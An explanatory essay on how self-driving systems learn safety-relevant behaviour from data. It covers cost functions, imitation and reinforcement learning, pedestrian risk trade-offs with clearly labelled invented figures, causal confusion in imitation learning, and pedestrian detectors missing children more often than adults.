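# Safety-relevant behaviour that self-driving systems learn from data, and why it is hard to predict

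## How does a car learn to drive from data?

A self-driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle based on data from its cameras and other sensors. Early systems consisted largely of rules written by engineers. Today's systems rely heavily on neural networks, which are mathematical functions with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A computer adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples or earn a high score. The trained network can handle scenes that engineers didn't describe in advance, but it also learns behaviour they didn't specify. Some of this behaviour affects other people's safety, such as how much room the car leaves a cyclist or how much it delays a trip to make a collision less likely.

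Three companies illustrate the range of designs. Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs robotaxis with nobody at the wheel. Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD) Supervised, a driver-assistance system that requires a human driver to watch the road and stay responsible. Tesla also operates robotaxis. Wayve, a British start-up founded in 2017, supplies driving software to carmakers.

### One decision in two designs

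A car travelling at 30 miles an hour approaches a woman standing at the kerb, half turned to the road. It can hold its speed or slow down.

A modular system splits this problem among separately built programs. The first, perception, turns sensor readings into a list of objects. Engineers usually train it on many images in which people have marked the pedestrians. Training adjusts the network's weights until it finds pedestrians in new images, and so determines which patterns of pixels count as a person. But an engineer decides which details the list can record about each object. In early systems, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a programmer might have had the software record a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. If the entry for a pedestrian holds only position and speed, it can't include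 the fact that she is looking at her phone, so the later programs can't use it.

The prediction stage takes the list and estimates where everyone on it will be over the next few seconds. Engineers choose the number of seconds and the form of the forecast. The forecast itself, say a 2 per cent chance that a pedestrian steps out, comes from a network trained on recordings of how people near roads have moved.

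The planning stage then compares the options using a cost function, a formula that assigns penalty points to bad outcomes. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that slowing down loses 2 seconds, and that the formula assigns 1 point per second of delay and 200 points for hitting a pedestrian, multiplied by the probability of hitting her. If that probability is 2 per cent, holding speed scores 0.02 × 200 = 4 points. Slowing scores 2 if it removes the danger entirely, so the car slows. It would hold its speed at any probability below 1 per cent, and a reviewer can find the reason in a line of code. If the 200 were changed to 50, the threshold would rise to 4 per cent and the car would drive past her without braking.

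An end-to-end model has no such line. A single trained network replaces the separately built modules and turns sensor input into a driving plan. In *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026), the head of Tesla's AI team, put the input at roughly two billion tokens (small units of data) for 30 seconds of driving and the output at two tokens, the next steering command and the next acceleration. Engineers still choose the sensors, the layout of the network, the clips it trains on and the measure of a good answer. Training determines the rest, including whether the woman's posture matters and how much the car brakes for a given chance that she steps out. The car still trades delay against danger, since it slows for some people and not for others, but the exchange rate is spread across the network's weights, where nobody can look it up.

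A network can also learn to brake in response to the wrong cue. Elluswamy gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking. Tesla's engineers therefore have the network produce extra outputs, such as the vehicles and road edges it has detected, and they inspect these when the car makes a mistake.

Tesla gave up the readable formula because, according to Elluswamy, nobody could write a good one. He often shows a clip of a large puddle. One rule keeps the car out of the oncoming lane and another keeps it out of deep water, and the right choice depends on whether anything is coming and how far ahead the cameras can see. In a 2025 post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*, he called such cases "mini-trolley problems" and claimed that robots trained on human data "learn values that are aligned with what humans value".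 The puddle example is good evidence that hand-written rules conflict, but it doesn't show that pedestrians, or the drivers themselves, would endorse the balance a network learns from human drivers.

Waymo objects for different reasons, though both companies are defending products they sell. Srikanth Thirumalai, its head of onboard software, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best and largest models still hallucinate, producing confident output with no basis in the input. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that engineers struggle to trace how a pure end-to-end system reaches a decision.

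The two approaches are also closer than the argument suggests, because "end-to-end" has more than one meaning. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov, quoted in Understanding AI, uses it to describe how a system is trained, not how it is laid out. Engineers can keep several components and still train them together, by passing the error in the final driving decision back through all of them to correct each one's weights. Each component then has a name and a separate job, but training determines much of what passes between them.

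### How training sets the policy

A system's *policy* is the mapping from what it observes to what it does. In the example of the woman at the kerb, the policy maps the images of her to the pressure on the brake. Two cars with identical sensors can have different policies if their weights differ.

*Imitation learning* trains a neural network to reproduce recorded human driving. The network learns whether to slow down for people at the kerb from what the recorded drivers mostly did. Training usually works by reducing the geometric distance between the path the network plans and the path the human took (Shang, Chen and colleagues, *DriveDPO*, 2025).

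*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by trial and error to get the highest possible score, called the reward. It doesn't require human examples to copy. Developers mostly run the trials in simulation, where the car can hit simulated pedestrians thousands of times before it learns a better policy.

The *reward function* is the formula that produces the score, and a cost function is the same thing with the sign reversed. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used one of the simplest possible: +1 for reaching the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. They point out how much such a formula leaves open, since a car that collects the full reward may do so in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Other researchers spell out more. Shang and colleagues trained their network partly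 on a score from a driving simulator:

PDMS = NC × DAC × (5 × EP + 5 × TTC + 2 × C) / 12

NC records whether the car avoided causing a collision, and DAC records whether it stayed on drivable ground. A zero for either makes the whole score zero. EP stands for progress, TTC for time to collision (how long until impact if everyone carries on as they are) and C for comfort. Progress and time to collision count equally, with a weight of 5 each, and comfort has a weight of 2. A person chose these weights, but nobody chose what a network trained on the score will do about the woman at the kerb.

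*Self-play* is reinforcement learning in which copies of the same policy control the other road users. The simulated cars all improve together because they use the same weights, but they can learn conventions that human drivers do not share.

In a *closed-loop test*, the system's actions change what happens next. If the car brakes for a pedestrian, the simulated driver behind has to react. An *open-loop test* cannot show this reaction because it scores the car against a fixed recording, in which the traffic moves the same way whatever the car does.

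### Three senses of "adapting"

When people say that self-driving cars adapt or keep learning, they may mean any of three processes, which have very different consequences for anyone who wants to check the result.

The first is training before release, on the company's own computers. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, and smaller "student" models that learn to reproduce what the teachers do. Waymo also uses reinforcement learning in its simulator, with rewards and penalties for the car's actions. In its announcement of a new simulator, Waymo (2026) reports that the system covers billions of virtual miles and encounters many situations there long before it does on a road.

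The second is retraining on fleet data. Cars in service send back recordings, the company trains a new version, and every car receives it. At Waymo, an automated evaluator called the Critic flags poor driving in the logs. The company generates better alternatives to train on, tests the retrained system in simulation, and releases it once an internal safety review finds no unreasonable risk. Human drivers used to supply most of the data, but Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds theirs, so the system increasingly learns from edited versions of its own past driving.

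Tesla works on a similar cycle with a much larger pool of cars. In a February 2026 talk, Elluswamy estimated that the fleet could produce 500 years of driving every day, of which Tesla collects only the unusual parts. He also gave an example of a correction, in which an earlier version of the software had passed rather close to a pedestrian walking a dog and the human driver had stepped in. Tesla recreated the scene in its simulator, ran the newer network on it, and found that the car now kept further away. In his account, both the old and the new behaviour were learned, and engineers judged the result. He did not give the car's distance from the pedestrian for either version.

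There is less evidence for Wayve. A funding announcement on the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan website describes a model trained on data from more than 70 countries and a wide range of vehicles. This is consistent with periodic retraining, but it does not establish how often a customer's car would get a new version.

The third sense is learning inside the car, with weights that change as it drives. Wayve started close to this. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* describes the company's first demonstration, a system that learned to drive in a day from camera footage while a safety driver occasionally corrected it. Commercial systems probably don't learn this way, since Waymo and Tesla both describe tests between training and release that would make little sense if the weights kept changing afterwards. In-car learning would also be hard to reconcile with guidance from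 the United Nations forum on vehicle rules. UNECE's *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024) asks developers to validate AI systems before deployment and not to let updates significantly change certified functions without renewed certification.

Fixed weights make testing easier because every car with the same software version and hardware drives the same way. They also mean that one update can change how a whole fleet drives. Not every country requires outside review of an update before release. European authorities approve a system in advance, whereas in the United States manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards, according to the Dutch vehicle authority RDW. Tesla can therefore send new driving software to American cars without prior approval, Electrek (2026) notes.

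### What Waymo, Tesla and Wayve run in 2026

Waymo's cars run on a model with three main parts. One fuses camera, radar and lidar (laser ranging) data for fast reactions. Another, a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini, interprets rare scenes such as a vehicle on fire. The third, a decoder, combines the outputs of the other two, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Error signals run through the whole model during training, so it is end-to-end in Anguelov's sense, but it also produces explicit lists of objects and road features that engineers can check.

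A separate validation layer on board then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it. This is the closest thing to a hand-written safeguard that the three companies have described. But Waymo calls the layer AI-based and mentions reinforcement learning among its techniques, so it is unclear how much of it people wrote by hand. A check for legality and imminent collision also might not catch a car that passes the woman at a lawful 30 miles an hour when a careful driver would have slowed.

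Tesla has gone furthest in removing hand-written code. Version 12 of FSD, which reached ordinary customers as a test version in January 2024, replaced more than 300,000 lines of code for city streets with a single network, according to release notes reported in 42HOW's *End-to-End*. By June 2026, Elluswamy said, Tesla had shipped its self-driving software to 1.3 million vehicles and was running robotaxis with nobody inside in Austin, Houston and Dallas. Each car carries two computers with copies of the network that cross-check each other. This protects against a hardware fault but not against bad driving behaviour the network has learned, because both copies share it. People at Tesla still decide which clips to train on and what to reward, though Elluswamy mentions rewards and reinforcement learning only in passing.

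Wayve also presents its system as one end-to-end model. During a demonstration drive in Detroit, a Wayve employee told Tech Brew (2025) that the ride "doesn't feel programmed" because the company trains on driving data. On the same drive, the car waited for a cyclist to cross before it turned right. Yet Wayve's diagram of the system includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI could find no details of what it does. Computer Weekly's *Wayve gears up with end-to-end AI for autonomous vehicles* reports that Wayve's software is also designed to work with active safety software from the chipmaker Qualcomm, so a customer's car may contain conventional safeguards that Wayve did not build. Few members of the public have encountered the system yet. Nissan plans to sell cars with Wayve's driver assistance from 2027, according to SoftBank Vision Fund's *Reimagining the road to self-driving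 cars*.

Nearly all of this information depends on what the companies choose to disclose. The descriptions of the networks' design come from Waymo's blog, third-party transcripts of Elluswamy's talks, interviews, and investors' pages. Understanding AI is independent, but its comparison draws on company papers and conversations with executives. The closest thing to an outside check is the Dutch approval of FSD Supervised. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads. Those tests examined how the European version behaves, and RDW says that version is not comparable with the American one. RDW also cannot always publish what manufacturers share with it in confidence.

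The companies say that people choose the training data, the rewards and some outer limits. Training largely determines how early the car brakes for the woman at the kerb and how much room it leaves when passing her. Anyone judging whether the car takes acceptable risks with her first needs to find out which choices affecting her safety were made by a person and which came from training.

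## What would it mean for a learned driving policy to accept more pedestrian risk?

A learned driving policy "accepts" a risk to pedestrians when the car could have driven in a way that made an injury less likely but didn't. The word describes the car's behaviour, not a judgement by the network about what a pedestrian's safety is worth. Almost all driving, even careful driving, accepts some risk in this sense, so anyone who complains about a car has to specify how much extra risk it imposes, on whom, and compared with what.

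### Crash dilemmas and ordinary driving

Public discussion of the subject often begins with the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway tram so that it kills one person instead of five. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) describes the usual version for cars, in which a child runs into the road near the mouth of a tunnel and the car is going too fast to stop. The car can either hit the child or swerve into the tunnel entrance and kill its occupant.

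In the story, a crash is certain, the car has exactly two options and the outcome of each is known. Cars in traffic have far less information. In another of Goodall's examples, a car estimates a 90 per cent chance that there is a pedestrian on the pavement ahead, a 70 per cent chance that she will run into the road, and a 98 per cent chance that its blind spot is clear. Multiplying the first two figures gives a 63 per cent chance that somebody steps out, compared with a 2 per cent chance that there is a vehicle in the blind spot. What the car should do also depends on how bad each crash would be.

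The trolley problem also leaves out time. Roff (2018) points out in *The folly of trolleys* that a self-driving car makes a long sequence of decisions under uncertainty, each of which limits the ones after it. Suppose a child steps out from between parked vans 10 metres ahead. Assume the brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is hard braking on a dry road. From 30 km/h, the car stops in about 8.5 metres and misses the child. From 40 km/h, it would need about 13.3 metres, so it hits the child at roughly 26 km/h. In both cases the car brakes as hard as it can and doesn't choose between victims. Whether it hits the child depends on how fast it was going before the child stepped out.

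Keeling (2019) still defends trolley cases in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, rejecting four arguments for dismissing them, including that they are not going to happen. Goodall also finds them useful for testing principles. He applies the rule "always maximise safety" to a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom wears a helmet. Under this rule, the car would hit the rider with the helmet, which many people would call unfair. In ordinary traffic, the same rule might make a car leave slightly less room whenever it overtakes a helmeted rider, which seems unfair for the same reason. Dilemmas can therefore expose a bad principle, but we learn little from them about how much risk a car imposes when no crash is imminent, which is nearly all the time.

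### Bull bars, lane positions and crosswalks

*The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) compares the trolley problem with the bull bar, a metal frame on the front of a vehicle that protects it in a collision, for instance with a large animal. The frame can also make an impact worse for a pedestrian. A driver who fits one doesn't choose to injure anybody and will probably never hit anyone. But if a million drivers fit them, some injuries shift from people inside vehicles to people outside. A regulator can object to that shift on the basis of crash statistics, without asking what any driver intended.

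A driving policy can shift injuries in the same way. If it leaves pedestrians a little less room than it could, almost every trip will be unaffected, and the effect will appear only in the totals. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024) uses the term "statistical trolleys" for the idea that when a situation occurs a million times, some collisions become unavoidable in the aggregate. The paper also notes that the trolley comparison ignores the trade-off between how likely a collision is and how severe it would be. A bull bar mostly changes the severity, while a higher speed raises both.

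Learned behaviour is harder to spot than a bull bar, which anyone can see and an inspector can order removed. A habit of passing people 20 centimetres closer is not a separate part, and it shows up only if somebody measures the gaps. Learned behaviour also fits awkwardly into the categories that Bonnefon and colleagues use. They describe the usual idea of a safe car as an "implicit ethical agent", a machine whose makers constrain it to avoid bad outcomes such as casualties but which neither learns nor encodes any ethics. Such a car tries not to crash but has no basis for choosing when every path will hurt someone. A learned policy may also contain no explicit ethics, yet its speeds and gaps distribute risk among road users whenever it drives.

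Goodall proposes risk management as an alternative to the trolley problem. It weighs each bad outcome by its probability, as the cost function for the woman at the kerb did. He illustrates it with a Google patent about a car stuck behind a truck that hides the traffic light. Moving into the left lane would give the car a better view, but with a small risk of hitting a vehicle that its sensors had missed. The car therefore needs a way to compare a better view with a possible crash.

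Another Google patent concerns lane position. A self-driving car is in the middle lane of a motorway, with a large truck on its left and a small car on its right. A crash with the truck would probably be worse, so the car can lower the total risk by moving towards the small car. Goodall expects that, over millions of miles, truck drivers would have slightly fewer crashes than drivers of small cars. This is a *risk transfer*, a change in behaviour that lowers risk for one group of road users and raises it for another. Goodall thinks it seems unfair, even if it is legal, because nobody asked the people in the small cars.

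The rule determines who the risk shifts to. Krügel and Uhl note that the patented system can also take into account the vulnerability of other road users, and a car on that setting would keep further from a cyclist. A manufacturer can build in either rule without realising it. Goodall gives the example of a car whose designers, wanting only to improve safety, make it follow at a longer distance behind vehicles that do more damage in a crash. Heavier vehicles tend to do more damage, so the car would follow small, cheap cars more closely, and their owners, who may have lower incomes, would have more of the crashes.

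In a 2018 essay for The Conversation, the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich recalls joining engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research. He expected to discuss whether a car should save its passengers or the people outside, but the lab meetings were about how a car should approach a crosswalk. He had thought this was an easy question, but the view may be poor, and it is often hard to tell whether somebody nearby wants to cross. At any speed above walking pace, the car can't avoid a child who runs out at the last second. Walking pace is too slow to be useful, so the car has to drive at a faster speed that balances the pedestrian's safety against the passenger's journey.

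Human drivers each strike this balance in their own way, whereas a fleet with shared software strikes it the same way in every car. Himmelreich writes that "Algorithms become policy" (he means public policy, not the mapping from observations to actions). He adds that training cars to imitate people doesn't solve the problem, because engineers would still make wide-ranging decisions about safety and mobility.

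Designers would often make choices about pedestrian risk indirectly. In *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, Basl and Behrends imagine two programmers arguing about how much training data should show unavoidable crashes. One wants none, because crashes are rare and the car would be safer if it trained on typical driving. The other wants half. If the first programmer wins, the trained car will still do something when a crash is unavoidable, but nobody will have chosen what. It might swerve into the larger of two groups, even though the same training saved more lives overall. Basl and Behrends conclude more generally that designers can't settle how a car behaves in one situation in isolation, because training for that situation affects its behaviour in others. By the same reasoning, an engineer who adds clips to improve motorway merging could unintentionally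 change how fast the car approaches a crosswalk.

### A worked example

The size of a trade-off can be calculated from the time a manoeuvre saves and the risk it adds. The injury rates in this example are invented.

A car passes 100 metres of parked vehicles, and a pedestrian might step out from behind them. The pass takes 12 seconds at 30 km/h and 9 seconds at 40 km/h, so the faster speed saves 3 seconds. Suppose the chance of seriously injuring a pedestrian is 1 in 100 million passes at 30 km/h and 1.5 in 100 million at 40 km/h.

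Extra risk per pass = 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 in 100 million, or 1 in 200 million

Time saved per extra injury = 200 million × 3 seconds = 600 million seconds

600 million seconds ÷ 3,600 ≈ 167,000 hours ≈ 19 years

A policy that drives past at 40 km/h therefore saves about 19 years of travel time for each additional serious injury. This is its *implied trade-off*, the rate at which its behaviour exchanges one outcome for another. It equals the time saved per manoeuvre divided by the increase in the probability of serious injury.

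A single car that made 50 such passes a day would take about 11,000 years to cause one extra injury, but a fleet of 10,000 such cars would take about 13 months. Neither a passenger nor an engineer on a test drive could notice the difference in risk, though both might notice that the trip was quick.

We can narrow the estimate by considering a faster speed that the car avoids. At 50 km/h the pass would take 7.2 seconds, 1.8 seconds less than at 40. Suppose this raised the risk of serious injury from 1.5 to 3.0 in 100 million. The extra speed would then save only about 3.8 years of travel time per additional injury. A policy that chooses 40 km/h over 30 and 50 behaves as if avoiding one serious injury were worth more than 3.8 years of travel time and less than 19.

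Goodall cites the US Department of Transportation's 2015 recommended values of $13.30 for an hour of one person's travel time and $9.4 million for preventing a death. With one person in the car, 19 years (167,000 hours) of travel time is worth about $2.2 million. With these values, the faster speed passes a cost-benefit test only if a serious injury counts for less than roughly a quarter of a death. Goodall warns that the $9.4 million is meant for ranking safety improvements that reduce small risks to many people, and that paying it doesn't entitle anyone to kill a particular person.

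The calculation is very sensitive to the injury estimate. If the risk at 40 km/h were 2.0 in 100 million instead of 1.5, the gain would halve to about 9.5 years. A learned policy may trade time against injury at different rates on different streets. It might be very cautious near a school and much less cautious outside a bar, and an average over all its driving would hide the difference.

### More risk than what?

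People who say that a self-driving car takes too much risk with pedestrians may mean that it injures them more often than human drivers do on the same roads, that it injures them more often than it would if it drove differently, or that pedestrians make up a larger share of the people who still get hurt. The invented figures below show that some of these claims can be true while others are false.

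| Serious injuries per billion km | Pedestrians | Car occupants | Total | Pedestrians' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 10 | 30 | 40 | 25% |
| Car with a learned policy | 6 | 6 | 12 | 50% |
| Same car, slower past parked vehicles | 4 | 6 | 10 | 40% |

Compared with human drivers, the learned policy cuts total injuries by 70 per cent and pedestrian injuries by 40 per cent, which doubles the pedestrians' share of the injuries. Its maker could truthfully say that it is much safer than a human driver for everyone. But it injures two more pedestrians per billion kilometres than the same car would at a lower speed.

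Comparing the car with human drivers requires their injury rates on similar roads, in similar weather and at similar times of day. Comparing it with what it could achieve is harder, because that means running it with a different policy, most likely in simulation, and estimating the injuries that would result. The pedestrians' share of injuries is easy to calculate, since it needs only a count of who got hurt, but it can easily be misread. In the table it rises because occupants' injuries fell by 80 per cent, and better seat belts could have the same effect without making any pedestrian less safe.

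A policy transfers risk to pedestrians only if their own risk goes up while somebody else's goes down, so a larger pedestrian share of the risk doesn't by itself show a transfer. The learned policy doesn't transfer risk compared with the slower version of the same car either, because the occupants are equally safe in both and gain only time. But if slowing down led other drivers to run into the back of the car, choosing the higher speed would also move risk from its occupants to pedestrians. A crash record that shows only the total isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

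### If all driving imposes risk

Every car on the road puts pedestrians at some risk, so one could object that a trade-off is unavoidable and its existence proves nothing. A car can impose no risk only by staying parked, and a car trained with a large enough penalty for crashing can learn to do that. Pedestrians also benefit from traffic, since they ride in cars at other times and depend on deliveries and ambulances.

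Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, offer a way to justify the risk that remains. They argue that whether a safety measure is in a person's interest depends on the risks at the time of the decision, not on who later gets hurt. Their example is a traveller whose friend advises him to fly from Egypt to South Africa because flying is much safer than going by boat. The advice is sound even if the plane crashes. Similarly, self-driving cars are in a pedestrian's interest if they lower her chance of injury, even if one later hits her.

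This is a good answer to the claim that the cars are worse than human drivers, provided they do lower her risk. It works less well against the claim that they could do better. If the friend had known of a safer flight that took slightly longer, the traveller could reasonably ask why he never mentioned it. The argument also has to hold for each person affected, so it can't justify a lane position that leaves drivers of small cars worse off than before, even if everyone else becomes much safer.

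A critic can accept all this and still object that nobody chose the particular trade-off or told the people who bear the risk. Questions that Goodall borrows from Sven Ove Hansson, a philosopher of risk, make this objection more precise. They include whether the people exposed to a risk benefit from it, had any say in it and can find out about it, and whether the decision-maker benefits from exposing them. When the car passes the row of parked vehicles faster, the passenger gains 3 seconds and the company can offer a quicker service. The pedestrian gains little or nothing from the extra speed and cannot find out that it adds to her risk. A legislature may have chosen the speed limit in public, but the limit is only a maximum and doesn't determine how fast to pass parked vans when children may be nearby.

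Human drivers don't publish their trade-offs either, and most couldn't state them. That weakens the complaint, but I don't think it removes it, because a company, unlike a driver, can estimate how its cars behave over millions of passes and change them all with one update. Goodall recommends risk management partly because investigators could trace the car's calculations after a crash and adjust the settings. He contrasts this with machine learning and other "black box" methods, whose reasoning investigators can't see as clearly.

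The engineers did choose the car's objectives, and Roff thinks it entirely reasonable to question them about that, though absurd to hold the car morally responsible. She also expects that engineers may be unable to know some of a learning system's judgements in advance. They can therefore be responsible for the training without having known the rate at which the policy would trade injuries for travel time. They could still estimate that rate after training and publish it. Some people who live beside the parked vehicles might think 19 years of travel time per injury is fair, but they can't accept or reject the figure unless someone tells them what it is.

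## How can human driving data teach a car to take risks with pedestrians?

The simplest objective in imitation learning is to make the average distance between the planned path and the human's path as small as possible:

minimise (1/N) × Σ ‖planned path − human path‖²

The sum runs over N recorded moments, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two paths over the next few seconds. Alternatively, the network can assign a probability to every possible action, and training then maximises the probability of what the human did:

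maximise (1/N) × Σ log P(human's action | sensor data)

Neither formula contains a term for pedestrians, collisions or injuries, so these affect training only through how the recorded drivers behaved. The network can learn to take risks if those drivers were careless. It can also do so if they were careful, because it never copies them perfectly. Some of its errors are far more dangerous than others, but the formulas don't distinguish between them.

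### Copying what drivers do at crosswalks

For *Identifying built environment factors influencing driver yielding behavior at unsignalized intersections* (2023), Li, Klavins and colleagues filmed 18 junctions without traffic lights in Minnesota. Drivers gave way in 40 per cent of 3,314 encounters with pedestrians. The rate was 70 per cent at the busiest site and zero at two quiet ones. Without the two busiest sites, the overall rate falls to about 17 per cent. Twelve of the junctions had no crosswalk markings, which may partly explain the low rates. Pedestrians waited about 9 seconds on average, and some had to stop halfway across.

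The formula determines what a network learns from such drivers. Suppose that 40 per cent of drivers stop at a junction, 60 per cent continue at 30 miles an hour, and nothing in the sensor data predicts who will do which. Under the likelihood formula, the network does best by giving stopping a probability of 40 per cent. If the car then always takes the most probable action, as the network built by Shang and colleagues does, it never stops at such junctions. Under the squared-distance formula, the best single answer is the average speed, 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 30 = 18 miles an hour, so the car would drive towards the pedestrian at a speed that none of the drivers chose.

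Real sensor data contains more clues, and training favours any clue that helps to predict the human's action. In Minnesota, the odds that a driver would yield fell by about 21 per cent for each extra mile an hour of speed. They were also about 81 per cent lower when a driver coming the other way had yielded. Li, Klavins and colleagues suggest that drivers may have assumed the pedestrian was no longer in their path. A car that copied this habit would be more likely to keep going when an oncoming car had just stopped for a pedestrian, who might by then be in the road. These drivers were not supplying training data, and a car company could record more careful ones, but a company that trains on its customers' driving will probably collect some of the same habits.

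Drivers also treat pedestrians differently by race. Himmelreich's essay in The Conversation cites research in Portland which found that twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white pedestrians before they could cross, and that black pedestrians waited a third longer. A network trained to imitate drivers could copy this behaviour without any label for race. If an image feature correlates with skin tone and helps predict whether the driver stopped, using it improves the network's training score.

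Experiments have found some evidence of unequal yielding, though not in policies trained on human driving. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose language models, which some researchers want to use to guide cars. The researchers described 3,157 scenes in text, each with a pedestrian who intended to cross, and changed only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small open model, chose to stop in 92 per cent of scenes when the text gave no gender, 61 per cent when the pedestrian was female and 10 per cent when the pedestrian was "paralysed". GPT-4o nearly always stopped, with differences of around half a percentage point between descriptions.

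The paper's title attributes such biases to human drivers, but Qwen-3's results don't fit that explanation well. Li, Klavins and colleagues review earlier field studies in which drivers yielded more often to women and to people with white canes, whereas Qwen-3 stopped less often for women than for men. The experiment is better evidence that a model's yielding can depend on traits its developers never meant it to use.

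### Near-misses barely affect the average

The Minnesota recordings contain only 16 close calls, about 1 in 200 encounters, although a single observer judged which encounters counted as close calls. If 1 per cent (an invented figure) of a company's training clips showed a driver meeting a pedestrian, about 1 clip in 20,000 would show a close call at the Minnesota rate.

Two hypothetical networks are trained on those clips. Network A has an average squared error of 1 on ordinary clips and 100 on close calls, where its path is ten times as far from the human's as on ordinary clips. Network B has no error on close calls but an average squared error of 1.01 on ordinary clips.

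Network A's average loss = 1 + 99/20,000 ≈ 1.005

Network B's average loss ≈ 1.01

Training would favour network A because its 1 per cent improvement in ordinary driving, which no passenger would notice, outweighs its complete failure in the situations that matter most to pedestrians.

Recordings of close calls are also poor training examples. A typical one might show a driver who approached too fast and then braked hard, and the training objective treats both actions as correct because the human did them. A more careful driver would have slowed earlier and avoided the close call, but that recording would look like ordinary driving and would not be marked as the better example.

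### Stopping short and overshooting cost the same

Suppose the recorded driver stops 2 metres before a crosswalk. Plans that stop 3 metres earlier or 3 metres later both have a squared error of 9. The early stop means a slightly odd wait for the passenger, but the late stop leaves the car 1 metre inside the crosswalk. Shang and colleagues identify this symmetry as a basic safety problem with imitation. They also point out that a small sideways deviation while overtaking can cause a collision but receives only a small penalty because the path is still so similar to the human's.

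Symmetry also removes any safety margin when the network is unsure. Human stopping points vary even in scenes that look identical. If training charges the same for each metre of error in either direction, the best plan is the median, which is further forward than half of the recorded drivers stopped. Suppose that overshooting cost nine times as much per metre. At the best stopping point, the expected costs of moving slightly forward or back would balance:

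9 × P(human stopped earlier) = 1 × P(human stopped later)

The car would then stop earlier than nine out of ten human drivers. But somebody would have to choose that proportion, and so decide how much caution to add to what human drivers do.

### Learning the wrong reason to brake

A network can also match the human's braking almost perfectly without responding to whatever the human braked for. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) describes a classic example where the camera images include a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. People usually hold the brake for a while, so a light that is on now predicts braking a moment later very well.

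Suppose a 30-second recording has 10 frames a second, and the driver brakes for 3 seconds to let a pedestrian cross. A network that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame matches the driver in 298 of the 300 frames, or over 99 per cent. Its only errors are missing the first frame of braking and releasing the brake one frame late. But if the network drove the car, it would never brake, because the light comes on only after braking has started.

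De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, studied the problem in Atari games by displaying the player's previous action on the screen as a misleading cue. They also cited an earlier driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions did better on validation recordings but drove worse than one without them. A developer who chose between the two by validation score would have picked the one that drove worse.

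Their remedy involved testing different causal explanations by acting in the environment, which is hard to do safely on a street. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) proposed a method that needs only recordings, for cases where the misleading cue is the previous action. *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applied causal learning to the "inertia problem", in which a stationary car tends to stay stationary because stationary cars in the recordings usually do. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) proposed a method based on predicting changes in the action, which a network can't get right by repeating what it just did. The paper reports better results than earlier solutions.

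A cruder option is to hide the car's earlier positions from the network. *Exposing the Copycat Problem of Imitation-based Planner* (2025) describes how Bansal and colleagues did this in half of the training examples, but the paper still treats copying as a significant challenge and proposes a closed-loop simulator to expose it. A network without its own history can also learn other shortcuts. In heavy traffic, the brake lights of the car ahead predict braking very well. A car that relied on them could drive smoothly in a queue but fail to stop when it was the first to reach a crosswalk.

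### Detectors miss more children than adults

The car may also fail to detect a pedestrian, and it misses some people more often than others. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight detectors, which are networks that draw a box around each person in an image. They used 8,311 street images from four datasets, three European and one American, and labelled 19,524 adults and 591 children. Each person was at least 50 pixels tall in the image and had little or nothing in front of them. The researchers counted a person as missed if none of a detector's boxes overlapped enough with the correct one.

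| Average miss rate of the eight detectors | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 23.8% | 43.9% |
| Daytime | 18.8% | 41.3% |
| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% |

Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. Li, Chen and colleagues suggest the main reason may be that children are smaller, so they cover fewer pixels and give the detector less information. The night-time rates for children are less certain because they are based on only about 70 children.

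The gap between children and adults was no smaller in the more accurate detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed only 5.1 per cent of adults but 26.6 per cent of children, about five times the rate. CSP, which was much less accurate, missed 37.7 per cent of adults and 50.4 per cent of children. Choosing Cascade R-CNN over CSP would make both groups safer, but children would make up a larger share of the people the car missed.

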